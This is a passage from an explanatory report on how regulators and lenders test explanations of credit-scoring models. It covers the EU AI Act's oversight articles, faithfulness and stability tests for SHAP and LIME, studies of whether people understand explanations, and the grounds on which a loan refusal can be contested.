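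The proposal is strongest for uses in which mistakes soon become visible and mostly harm the firm. The bank's fraud detector is a good candidate if a flag leads only to a phone call, because the call usually reveals whether the payment was genuine. The proposal is weakest for refusals, where errors tend to stay hidden and harm the applicant. Nothing like the capital floor limits the harm to someone a lender wrongly turns away. A supervisor's waiver would not release a lender from the GDPR or Regulation B, so a lender whose model qualified for a waiver could still be unable to write a lawful refusal letter.

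Either approach requires supervisors who can judge what firms show them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training these supervisors will not be easy, since even interpretable models can be hard to understand.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is law and covers more than finance. Its Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems, including those that rank job applicants. For the uses listed in Annex III, these articles take effect in December 2027.

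Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

Article 14 requires providers to make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

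"Interpret" here refers to understanding the system's output, whereas the FSI's "interpretability" concerns the model's inner workings. How much understanding this requires is open to argument. Suppose a system gives a candidate 62 out of 100. On a lenient reading, the recruiter can interpret the score if she knows that 62 is below average and that the system is unreliable for people who have changed careers. On a stricter reading, she also needs to know what lowered this candidate's score.

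Article 14 favours the stricter reading. If a candidate's score fell because of a two-year gap in employment, and her letter explains that she was caring for a parent, the recruiter has good grounds to override the score, but can't act on them without knowing that the gap lowered it. But phrases such as "where applicable" and "as appropriate and proportionate" suggest that the Act does not require an individual explanation from every system. It certainly does not require every high-risk system to use a model that people can read.

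The articles also affect who is at fault. If the recruiter cannot interpret the score because the provider's instructions contain nothing useful about it, the provider has probably breached Article 13. If the instructions are good but her employer never trained her to use them, the employer has probably breached Article 26. The financial guidelines mostly make the firm that uses the model responsible for both problems.

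The table below compares how the main texts treat an output that nobody at the organisation can explain.

| Text | Breach, weakness or neither | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Neither | The guidance is not enforceable, but supervisors can act on a resulting violation of law or unsafe practice |
| Canada: Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | Weakness | A firm may still approve the model with compensating controls or a justification |
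| UK: SS1/23 | Weakness | Poor explainability makes a model count as more complex, which brings closer scrutiny |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines, life cycle controls from October 2028 | Probably a weakness | Firms apply the expectations in proportion to their risk |
| Insurance: IAIS paper of 2025 | Weakness | Insurers should add safeguards or consider a simpler model |
| UAE: *Model Management Standards* | Breach, if the bank uses a third-party model that it does not fully understand | Such a model is not fit for purpose |
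| EU: AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, from December 2027 for Annex III uses | Breach, if a high-risk system's design or instructions leave deployers unable to interpret its output | The provider has a legal duty to make interpretation possible |

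## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A reviewer can check an explanation of the invented lender's table of points by reading the table. If the lender replaces the table with a neural network, a separate method such as SHAP or LIME produces the explanation, and the reviewer needs experiments to check whether it is true of the network. Some experiments test the explanation's faithfulness, and others test its stability, which is whether it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.

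### How the reference case changes the reasons

Even an exact calculation can produce a misleading reason. SHAP divided the refused applicant's 40 points above the reference case into 20 for low income, 15 for high debt and 5 for short credit history. The shares come from the Shapley formula:

> share of feature i = sum over every S of [ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out feature i (including the empty group), and s is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score of someone with the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference case's values for the rest. The second bracket is the rise in the score when feature i joins the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. An exclamation mark means multiplying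 a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1.

For low income, the calculation runs as follows:

| Features already added | Score before | Score after | Rise | Fraction of orders | Rise × fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| High debt | 15 | 45 | 30 | 1/6 | 5.00 |
| Short history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| Both | 20 | 50 | 30 | 1/3 | 10.00 |
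| Share | | | | | 20.00 |

This reference case has none of the three risk signs. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who has high debt and scores 15. Both people have high debt, so debt gets no share of the difference between their scores. Low income always adds 30 points, 10 on its own and 20 for its combination with high debt.

| Feature | Share against a score of 10 | Share against a score of 15 | Her score if only this feature were cured |
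|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20 | 30 | 20, accepted |
| High debt | 15 | 0 | 25, accepted |
| Short history | 5 | 5 | 45, refused |

If the lender gives the two largest shares as reasons in its letter, the second reason changes from debt to credit history. The applicant might then spend years building a longer history and still be refused, although paying off debt would have got her the loan.

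Both calculations are correct. The second explains why she scored worse than someone who also has high debt, so debt cannot be part of that difference. The lender's mistake is presenting this result as the reason it refused her.

Lenders choose different reference cases. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, wrote its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) after discussions with large US banks. The framework reports that many SHAP tools use a random sample of the data used to develop the model. Many lenders replace this with a sample of approved applicants, while others use everyone who applied or measure the distance from the best possible score. Regulation B's two comparison methods also use different groups.

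When the reference is a group, SHAP averages the shares over its members. Suppose some members have high debt and the others have no risk signs. Debt's share falls as the proportion with high debt rises. Once that proportion passes two thirds, credit history becomes the second reason. The invented lender accepts people with high debt if their income is not low, so a sample of its approved applicants could easily reach that point.

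### Resetting the named inputs

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the inputs that an explanation names and see whether the score responds. FinRegLab describes a version that lenders can run on a sample of refused applicants:

1. Score a refused applicant and record the reasons the tool gives.
2. Take one reason and replace the inputs behind it with those of a randomly chosen applicant from among the best.
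3. Run the altered application through the model. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list.
4. Repeat this with several good applicants and average the improvement.
5. Do the same for reasons that the tool ranked too low to put in the notice. On average, they should improve the score less than the reasons in the notice.

The letter that gives income and credit history as reasons would pass the first four steps, because curing the short history improves the score from 50 to 45. It would fail the fifth and last step, because curing the debt improves the score by 25 points and the letter doesn't mention debt. A lender that skipped that step would approve a misleading letter.

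When several inputs measure nearly the same thing, the tester has to change them together. In FinRegLab's worked example, the four largest SHAP values all concern late payments on credit cards, so a notice that listed them separately would give the same reason four times. They add up to 0.7, compared with 0.2 for using too much of the available credit and 0.1 each for unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy. The tester replaces all four inputs with those of an applicant who has never paid late. The predicted risk falls and late payments disappear from the list of reasons, which supports giving them as a reason. Replacing only one of the four might have had little effect, because the other three would still show late payments.

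The test can also reject a true reason. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a recent bankruptcy or three missed payments, and an applicant has both. She is still refused if only one is reset, so neither appears to matter. FinRegLab acknowledges that the method gives no "perfect ground truth", partly because the same risk can show up in several inputs. Testers can reduce this problem by also resetting reasons in pairs.

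### Results on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest public test of this kind on credit models. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University trained models on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 applicants whom one of the models would have refused. Technology companies and the researchers then used explanation tools to name four features that drove each refusal.

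Besides resetting the four features, the researchers ran a nearest-neighbour test. For each refused applicant, they looked for another person with very similar values on those features. If the four features drove the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. The table gives the average results for complex models with hundreds of features. The SHAP row covers the tools that listed the features that most raised predicted risk.

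| How the tool chose four features | Neighbours the model accepted | Change in predicted default risk after resetting | Refused applicants accepted after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | down 4 percentage points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | up 1 percentage point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | no change | 2% |

SHAP clearly found features that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. The results also depended on small choices in how a tool was used. Some SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so they could list a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. For the worst SHAP result, the model accepted 24% of the neighbours.

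The order partly reversed on a logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum of features. Resetting LIME's four features lowered the predicted risk by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for SHAP's. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME may do well here because it fits a weighted sum itself. A lender therefore cannot rely on a tool's results from one kind of model when using it on another.

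*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the faithfulness estimate, a score that compares the importance an explanation gives to features with the change in the prediction when those features change. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means complete agreement. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied a similar rank-based score to many models that were about equally good at the same task. The explanation methods SHAP and LIME averaged 0.63 and 0.71 on housing data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data, whose 11 chemical measurements tend to be correlated. Random attributions would score about 0, so both methods' explanations partly reflected the models, but on the wine data they often ranked the features wrongly.

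### Planting a known cause

A tester can also create data for which she knows which features matter. She invents a rule, generates cases that follow it, adds features that have no effect, trains a model on the data and checks whether the explanation tool identifies the right features.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) tested five attribution methods on such a benchmark, one of them Katakam's own. Each of the three tasks had 20 features, of which five or six determined the answer and the rest were random noise. The table shows the share of credit each method wrongly gave to the noise. Dividing the credit equally among all 20 features would have given the noise 70% or 75%.

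| Method | Weighted sum | Curved relationships | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Input × gradient | 30% | 46% | 54% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |

Every method did worst when features interacted, as income and debt do in the invented lender's table. LIME was nearly as good as SHAP on the weighted sum but hardly better than equal division on the interactions.

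The figures may exaggerate the errors, because Katakam planted the causes in the data rather than in the network being explained. On the two harder tasks, the network matched every training label, even though some were deliberately wrong. It could only do that by memorising cases, possibly using the noise features. If so, an explanation that credits those features could be faithful to the network. Because of this possibility, Katakam excluded cases that the network misclassified, but the network may also have relied on noise in the cases it got right.

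A lender can avoid the problem by writing the test model by hand. It could use its old table of points, add ten inputs that don't affect the score, and check whether the tool attributes any of the score to them. If it doesn't, the tool can identify which inputs affect the score in a simple model like this. It might still fail on the lender's neural network, which is far more complicated.

Real data has no planted cause, so Katakam used a test called remove-and-retrain. The tester replaces a method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy falls. The five methods gave almost the same results on a dataset of credit card defaults and another of incomes. On the income data, removing the top 5% to 10% of features raised accuracy slightly for four of the methods, from 81.5% to about 82%. The retrained model probably relied on other features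 that carried the same information. The test therefore measures whether a model can do without a feature, not whether the original model used it.

### Randomising the model

Another check tests whether an explanation depends on the model. Katakam credits it to a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The tester replaces the numbers the network learned in training with random ones, then generates a new explanation for the same applicant. The network then retains nothing it learned from past loans, so the explanation should change. If it still lists income and debt, the explanation tool must be picking up something other than what the network learned, such as which of the applicant's details are unusual.

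The invented lender could do the same by changing the points in its table. Suppose low income now adds 5, high debt 5 and short credit history 10, with a further 20 for having both a short history and high debt. The applicant still scores 50, but the SHAP shares are now 5 for income, 15 for debt and 20 for history, so a tool that still ranked income first would fail the test.

This test is good for ruling out bad tools, but a lender learns little from it about the tools that pass, because an explanation can change with the model and still rank the reasons wrongly.

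### Repeating the explanation

The simplest test of stability is to explain the same case twice with the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. On the first run, SHAP lists the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the loan length as the main reasons. On the second, the model and prediction are unchanged, but SHAP lists her savings, current account and credit history instead.

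The lists differ because practical versions of SHAP estimate the shares from random samples, including a sample of reference cases. Hwang and colleagues used 100 reference cases, a common setting, and repeated each explanation five times across four datasets and several types of model. Large differences between runs were widespread, even where the model was confident. They were also easy to miss, because a common measure of the distance between two sets of shares was often small even when the most important feature had changed.

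The invented lender shows how chance can reverse the order of two reasons. Suppose 60% of its reference population has high debt and the rest has no risk signs. The applicant's debt then has a true share of 6, just ahead of credit history's 5. But in about 9% of random samples of 100, at least 67 people will have high debt, and credit history will replace debt as the second reason. Roughly one letter in eleven would therefore give the wrong second reason, even by the lender's own method.

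Larger samples help, but they need more computation. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations became more stable as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which sample the software draws, makes every rerun identical, but only because each one repeats the same arbitrary sample. Summarising the reference data as a few clusters also made runs agree more closely in the experiments, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full data. A lender should therefore vary the sample while testing, and fix it only once the main reasons have stopped changing.

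A tester can also change an applicant's inputs slightly, confirm that the score has barely moved, and compare the explanations before and after. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes among the known weaknesses of explanation methods. The check on the score is essential because some small changes matter. If a rise of £1 takes an applicant out of the invented lender's low-income band, her score falls from 50 to 20, and the explanation ought to change.

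An explanation can pass these tests and still be false. A tool that gave every refused applicant "short credit history" as the reason would be stable, even if the model had refused many of them for other reasons.

### Comparing methods

Lenders often try to check one explanation method against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

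The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. On news articles, where each word was a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top features in the same position. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP had about 95% of their top features in common. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

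SHAP and LIME measure different things, so a difference in the size of their numbers is not a concern, and 24 of the 25 data scientists said that such numbers were not directly comparable. A difference in the main reasons, or in whether a feature helped or harmed the applicant, needs investigating. The reset test can often resolve the disagreement, because the lender can change each disputed feature and see how this affects the score.

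Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Katakam calls it circular to judge methods by whether they agree, since they may share a fault. Developers can produce agreement deliberately, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. Such a model may be easier to explain, but the lender would still need another test to show that the shared explanation is correct.

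In the tests by Blattner and colleagues, the more faithful tools agreed with each other more. On complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. When the researchers grouped features that carried similar information, the figure for SHAP rose to about 2.3. Some of the disagreement therefore came from naming different but similar measures, a difference an applicant would hardly notice in a letter.

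### Testing again after an update

A lender that retrains its model on new data has to repeat these tests, because the new model may reach the same decisions for different reasons. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. All 100 predicted defaults about equally well, with a median accuracy of 79.5%. SHAP consistently ranked the same features as most and least important, but the order of those in the middle varied between models.

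These rankings covered all accounts together, so they may make an individual's reasons look more stable than they are. A feature of moderate importance overall can decide one person's case. Blattner and colleagues compared different types of model and found that, for the same applicant, the features identified by the better SHAP tools overlapped by at most 30% between any two models. The tools may not be at fault, because different models can rely on different patterns in the data.

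A tester can use an approach like that of Hwang and colleagues to find out whether the model or the explanation tool caused a change in the reasons given for decisions. She explains the decisions for the same applicants under the old and new models with the same reference cases, then explains them several times under the new model with different reference samples. Suppose the main reason changes for 12% of applicants after the update, but also for 11% when only the sample differs. The tool is then too unstable to show whether the update had any effect. If the second figure is 1%, the model probably caused the change, and the lender should check that the new reasons are true of the new model.

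FinRegLab adds that some lenders track how often each reason appears in their notices. A sudden rise in "short credit history" may mean the model has changed, or just that more young people are applying.

### What an organisation can claim after testing

No test can check the explanation of a real model against an agreed right answer. People use these methods on models they cannot read, so they have nothing to compare the result with. Even being able to read the model would not give them a single right answer. Anyone can read the invented lender's table, yet SHAP's two sets of shares and LIME's weights are all correct calculations from it. The table gives the score for any set of features but does not specify how to divide the 20 points that low income and high debt add only when they occur together.

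Statements about what the model would do with different inputs are either true or false, and a reviewer can check them by running the model. If the lender writes, "We would have accepted you with less debt", the reviewer can lower the debt figure and see whether the model accepts the applicant. An attribution such as "Your debt contributed 15 points" is true only relative to a reference case, which the letter would also have to describe. Lenders that want explanations they can defend should therefore prefer statements about different inputs, and use attribution mainly to choose which inputs to change.

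Attribution can still be good evidence. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the research with Stanford, concluded that people can evaluate explanation tools systematically without a known right answer. Blattner and colleagues claim only that some tools did better than others, or better than features picked at random. They do not claim that the best tools found the most important features.

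Suppose the invented lender tests the letters it sent to 1,000 refused applicants. In 940 cases, resetting any input the letter cites improves the score more than resetting any input it omits. The lender can claim that its method usually identifies the inputs with the largest effect on the score, and it can report how often and by what test. It cannot claim that the reasons are complete, or that another sound method would have chosen the same ones. The other 60 letters may be misleading. Regulation B requires accurate reasons for each refusal, so a 94% success rate would be a poor justification for an inaccurate letter.

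The lender could reduce this risk by running the reset test on every letter before sending it. The test takes 280 runs of the model per refusal if there are 14 possible reasons and 20 good applicants to borrow values from. The sampling version of SHAP that Hwang and colleagues used can need more than 100,000 runs for one explanation, so the check would add little computation. An employee could then examine the letters that fail. Since people can build models whose explanations mislead a checker, someone independent of the developers should choose the test cases and run the tests.

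## Testing whether people can understand and challenge a decision

The invented lender could confirm that every letter names the right inputs and still not know whether any applicant understands the letters. To find out, it has to give the letters to people and test what they can do after reading them. A reader who understands a refusal should be able to predict how the lender would treat a similar case. She should also be able to get a wrong refusal reversed, which is much harder.

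### Measuring understanding

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people to predict a model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two forms of this test. In forward simulation, a person reads an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts what the model would do if part of the input changed.

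Suppose the lender shows participants its letter to the applicant with a low income, high debt and a short credit history. It asks them whether she would have been accepted with less debt (yes) or with a longer history (no). Participants who think any improvement would have been enough will get the second question wrong. The lender can also ask them to name a change that would have got her the loan. To test whether participants notice errors, it can include a decision that breaks its own rule, such as refusing someone with a low income but little debt.

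The raw score on such a test can mislead. If the lender accepts 80 of every 100 applicants, a participant who always answers "accepted" will be right 80% of the time without reading anything. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants therefore first made predictions without explanations, so that the researchers could measure how much the explanations improved their predictions.

Results vary between methods and tasks. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) tested a method called MC-BRP, whose users answered 84.1% of forward simulation questions correctly but only 75.0% of counterfactual ones. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier study with the same pattern, in which people also took longer over the counterfactual questions. It also reports an experiment in which several kinds of explanation improved predictions. In another, which used a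 simulated blood-sugar app, neither of the two kinds tested helped people predict the correct dose of insulin. A lender therefore has to test its own letters, even if it uses a method that worked elsewhere.

### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than testing whether they understand it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* also asked users to rate, from 1 to 7, whether an explanation showed them "why the system thought what it did", but users cannot know this from the explanation alone. The applicant may find the lender's letter clear and convincing and rate it 7, even if it wrongly gives a short credit history as the reason.

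*Features of Explainability* reports that people tend to rate counterfactual explanations favourably, but in one experiment it reviews, these explanations improved performance hardly more than other kinds did. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that people have understood a letter, though a low one is still a good reason to rewrite it, because people who find a letter confusing are unlikely to use it.

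Expert opinion has similar limits. For *The explanation dialogues*, researchers contacted about thirty GDPR experts and obtained nine completed questionnaires and six interviews. The experts played the part of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of loan refusals by a model that was right in 81.5% of test cases. All nine saw a global version of SHAP, which averages each factor's share of the model's output over many applicants. Each also saw two of three local explanations, which cover a single applicant: SHAP for that applicant; DICE, which lists altered versions of the applicant that the model would have accepted; and LORE, which states the rule behind the refusal and one that would have led to acceptance.

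| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Could the customer use it to contest the refusal? | Could she use it to check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DICE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Divided between "no" and undecided | Divided |

One expert thought DICE would "make a customer happy" by showing her how to improve her creditworthiness, but could not see how it would help her assess whether the bank had discriminated. A satisfaction survey would have recorded only the first opinion.

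With so few experts, the differences between methods may be due to chance. The experts also gave their opinions without having to challenge a decision. They judged one customer the model had correctly classed as high risk and another it had classed wrongly, and their answers were much the same for both. A test of whether an explanation helps people find wrong refusals has to include that task.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

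Many organisations have an employee check a model's output before acting on it. An explanation should help her reject wrong outputs, but it may only make her trust the model more.

Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) screened 853 papers for *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* and analysed 107 that contained experiments with users. Most of the experiments that measured acceptance found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice. Only a small share of the studies measured how well people then performed. Some of these found that explanations improved decisions, while others found no improvement or a decline, because of information overload or because people looked for confirmation of what they already believed.

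Few of the studies tested whether people noticed wrong advice. In one that did, counterfactual explanations helped. In another, explanations did little to help users verify the system's output. Most of the experiments took place online, and many used a mock-up instead of a working AI system, so they may not reliably predict how a loan officer behaves after hundreds of cases.

According to Reinhard and colleagues, a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that too much information can stop people from spotting a model's errors, even if they can predict its behaviour. A reviewer who does well on a simulation test may therefore still be bad at catching mistakes.

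In the same year, Bansal and colleagues examined how explanations affect "complementary team performance", in which a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. Persuasive explanations may make this less likely. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more without meaningfully improving average accuracy. Fewer people did better than the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw a neutral explanation or just the prediction.

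*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had a more favourable result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. A reviewer who was previously right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with them. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from no effect to a 33% increase. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

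Accuracy can improve even while reviewers catch fewer errors. Suppose a loan officer checks 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she accepts, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs she rejects, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 84 |

Her accuracy rises from 76% to 84% because she agrees with the model more often and the model is usually right. But she now accepts 12 wrong outputs instead of 8. If those outputs are refusals, the lender turns away four more people by mistake.

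A reviewer who recognises a problem may still not act on it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped participants recognise that a model was biased when the bias was direct, but not when it was indirect. However, explanations also made participants' own decisions less equal between men and women. The paper suggests participants may have used the explanations to rationalise the model's unfair predictions.

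An organisation may be able to limit this effect by choosing when to show explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without examining them closely. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust in the AI is low, so that the user does not dismiss good advice. Whenever an organisation shows explanations, it should test its reviewers on a mixture of right and wrong outputs and measure how many errors they catch, separately from their overall accuracy.

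### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

Reviewers will miss some errors, and the people affected then have to challenge them. A participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." The CJEU also linked the right to an explanation to a person's ability to contest a decision. But someone can understand why they were refused and still lack evidence against the refusal. A decision is contestable if the person affected can obtain evidence good enough to have it reversed when it is wrong.

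In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanation methods do not supply such evidence. They contrast contestability with recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different result. A borrower who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts that the refusal was right and asks what to improve, while one who contests the refusal believes that she would have repaid the loan.

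Their argument depends on two senses in which a decision can be correct. A decision is normatively correct if it fits the fact that the lender cares about, which is whether the borrower would repay. Nobody knows this in advance, so the lender decides by probability. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability for people with the borrower's true data. The lender's actual decision may differ from both:

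> Normatively correct: accept if y = 1
>
> Epistemically correct: accept if p(x) > t
>
> Actual decision: accept if p̂(x̃) > t

Here y is 1 if the borrower would repay and 0 if she would not. Her true data are x, and p(x) is the probability that someone with those data repays. The lender knows neither x nor p(x), so it uses the data it recorded, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. The threshold t reflects how much risk the lender accepts.

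Suppose the invented lender's neural network estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, and the lender accepts anyone above 80%. Among people with the same data as one applicant, 85% repay, but the network estimates her probability at 74%, so the lender refuses her. The refusal is epistemically wrong because 85% meets the lender's own standard. It is also normatively wrong if she would have repaid.

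Because these definitions take the lender's standards as given, a decision can be correct in both senses even if the threshold is too strict or the model discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside because other researchers already study them. They hope to give the borrower an argument that the lender cannot reject without abandoning its own principles. Such an argument matters because most disputes never reach a court.

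They then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What the borrower can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would repay | Facts the lender overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data warrant acceptance | Wrong input data, or equally good models that disagree |
| "Somewhere contestability" | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar to her | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
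| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model gives a wrong probability for someone similar to her | LIME |

### Why common explanations reveal only a nearby error

Explanations can expose errors when they conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should help.

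The counterfactual in this example conflicts with the expectation that a lender should treat nearly identical people alike. If the right decision is the same for both amounts, the model must be wrong about one of them. But it may have been right to refuse this applicant and wrong to approve someone with the other amount.

A simplified version of their counterexample shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender accepts anyone above 50%, and its model doubles every low probability. An applicant with a true probability of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, so the lender refuses her. A similar applicant with a true probability of 26% gets an estimate of 52%, so the lender accepts him. Both estimates are too high, but only the second leads to a wrong decision.

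LIME provides weaker evidence. For the same German applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, so the model treated a larger request as a point in her favour. If larger loans are never safer, and LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities near her case must be wrong. However, they may all still be on the correct side of the threshold. For example, if the lender accepts anyone with more than a 50% probability of repaying, an applicant whose true probability is 60% will be accepted even if the model estimates 70%.

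The Anchors method explains a decision by finding conditions under which the model makes the same decision in nearly all similar cases. For example, it might find that the model refuses nearly all similar applicants who have a certain type of bank account and want a loan for more than 31 months. A borrower might object that people with substantial savings should get such loans. If she is right, and enough similar applicants with substantial savings also meet the conditions for refusal, the model wrongly refuses at least one of them.

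In the paper's counterexample, however, the person does not meet the conditions of the common-sense rule. If a correct rule applied to the borrower and her savings were sufficient under it, the refusal would be wrong by the lender's own standard, although the rule would prove the error and the anchor would only help to explain it.

Common sense can also be mistaken. A lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, however similar they are otherwise. Applicants with very high incomes may have irregular earnings and so be riskier to lend to. Even if the borrower's intuition is right, most models make some errors, so finding one in a case similar to hers does not show that the lender should reverse the decision to refuse her.

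### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear directly on the borrower's own case. The least familiar is disagreement between equally good models, such as Lin and Wang's 100 credit models, which differed only in their random seed. Researchers call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, and call disagreement among them about a case predictive multiplicity.

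Suppose the lender trains 100 models in this way, and 60 would refuse the borrower while 40 would accept her. If the right decision is to accept her, 60 of the models are wrong. If it is to refuse her, 40 are wrong. So whatever the truth, at least 40% of the models are wrong about her:

> chance that a model from this process is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the share that accept her and the share that refuse her

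The result assumes that the lender recorded her data correctly and has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. The lender must also pick the models at random, or it could choose ones that support its decision.

This is strong evidence that the refusal was partly a matter of luck, but it doesn't show that acceptance would have been right. The formula also ignores whether the lender's model agrees with the majority, so it gives 10% whether 90 of the 100 models would refuse the borrower or 90 would accept her. She has a far stronger case if 90 would accept her, because the lender happened to choose one of the few models that reject her. An even split seems a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically.

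The models can agree and still be wrong. If they all learned from loans made in a district while its factory was closed, they may all refuse people who live there now. The formula would then give 0%, even though every model was wrong.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

A borrower who can prove that the lender used wrong data has the simplest case. Suppose an employee mistyped the income of the applicant who scored 50 in the invented lender's table of points, and her income was not actually low. The lender would have accepted her if it had used the correct figure. It could reply that the model may be wrong about her corrected data too, but it would then be questioning the model it relies on for everyone else.

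An error is grounds for reversing a decision only if correcting it would change the outcome. If a lender would still refuse an applicant after correcting a mistake in her credit history, for instance, the mistake is not grounds for reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people see the data about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

The remaining kind of evidence is a fact that was not among the model's inputs. A student accused of cheating can produce early drafts of her essay. A borrower who was refused a loan might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. The refusal may have been correct given the lender's data but wrong once the lender considers the contract.

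Freiesleben and colleagues try to prove that ideal decisions based on more evidence are wrong no more often, on average, than ideal decisions based on less. This is true if a lender accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail with a stricter threshold. Suppose 200 similar applicants each have an 81% chance of repaying, and the lender accepts anyone above 80%. It accepts them all, and 38 default. New evidence then shows that 100 of them have a 79% chance and the other 100 an 83% chance. The lender now refuses the first 100, of whom 79 would have repaid, and accepts the others, of whom 17 default, so its wrong decisions rise from 38 to 96.

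A threshold of 80% implies that a default costs the lender four times as much as a missed good loan. At that ratio, the extra evidence still benefits the lender, because its losses fall from 152 to 147 when each missed good loan counts as 1. So the general principle of considering all the evidence still holds, but following it does not guarantee fewer wrong refusals.

In practice, the lender has no model to estimate how much a job contract matters. The borrower has to persuade a person, and will submit only facts that help her case. The lender therefore needs staff who can weigh such evidence and have the authority to reverse a decision.

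Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The right to access personal data is well established, and submitting new facts fits the right to express a view. But the claim that people can demand a count of disagreeing models goes well beyond anything the CJEU has decided. Producing that count would also be expensive, because the lender would have to train many models that all meet its standards for accuracy and fairness.

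### Evidence that starts a review

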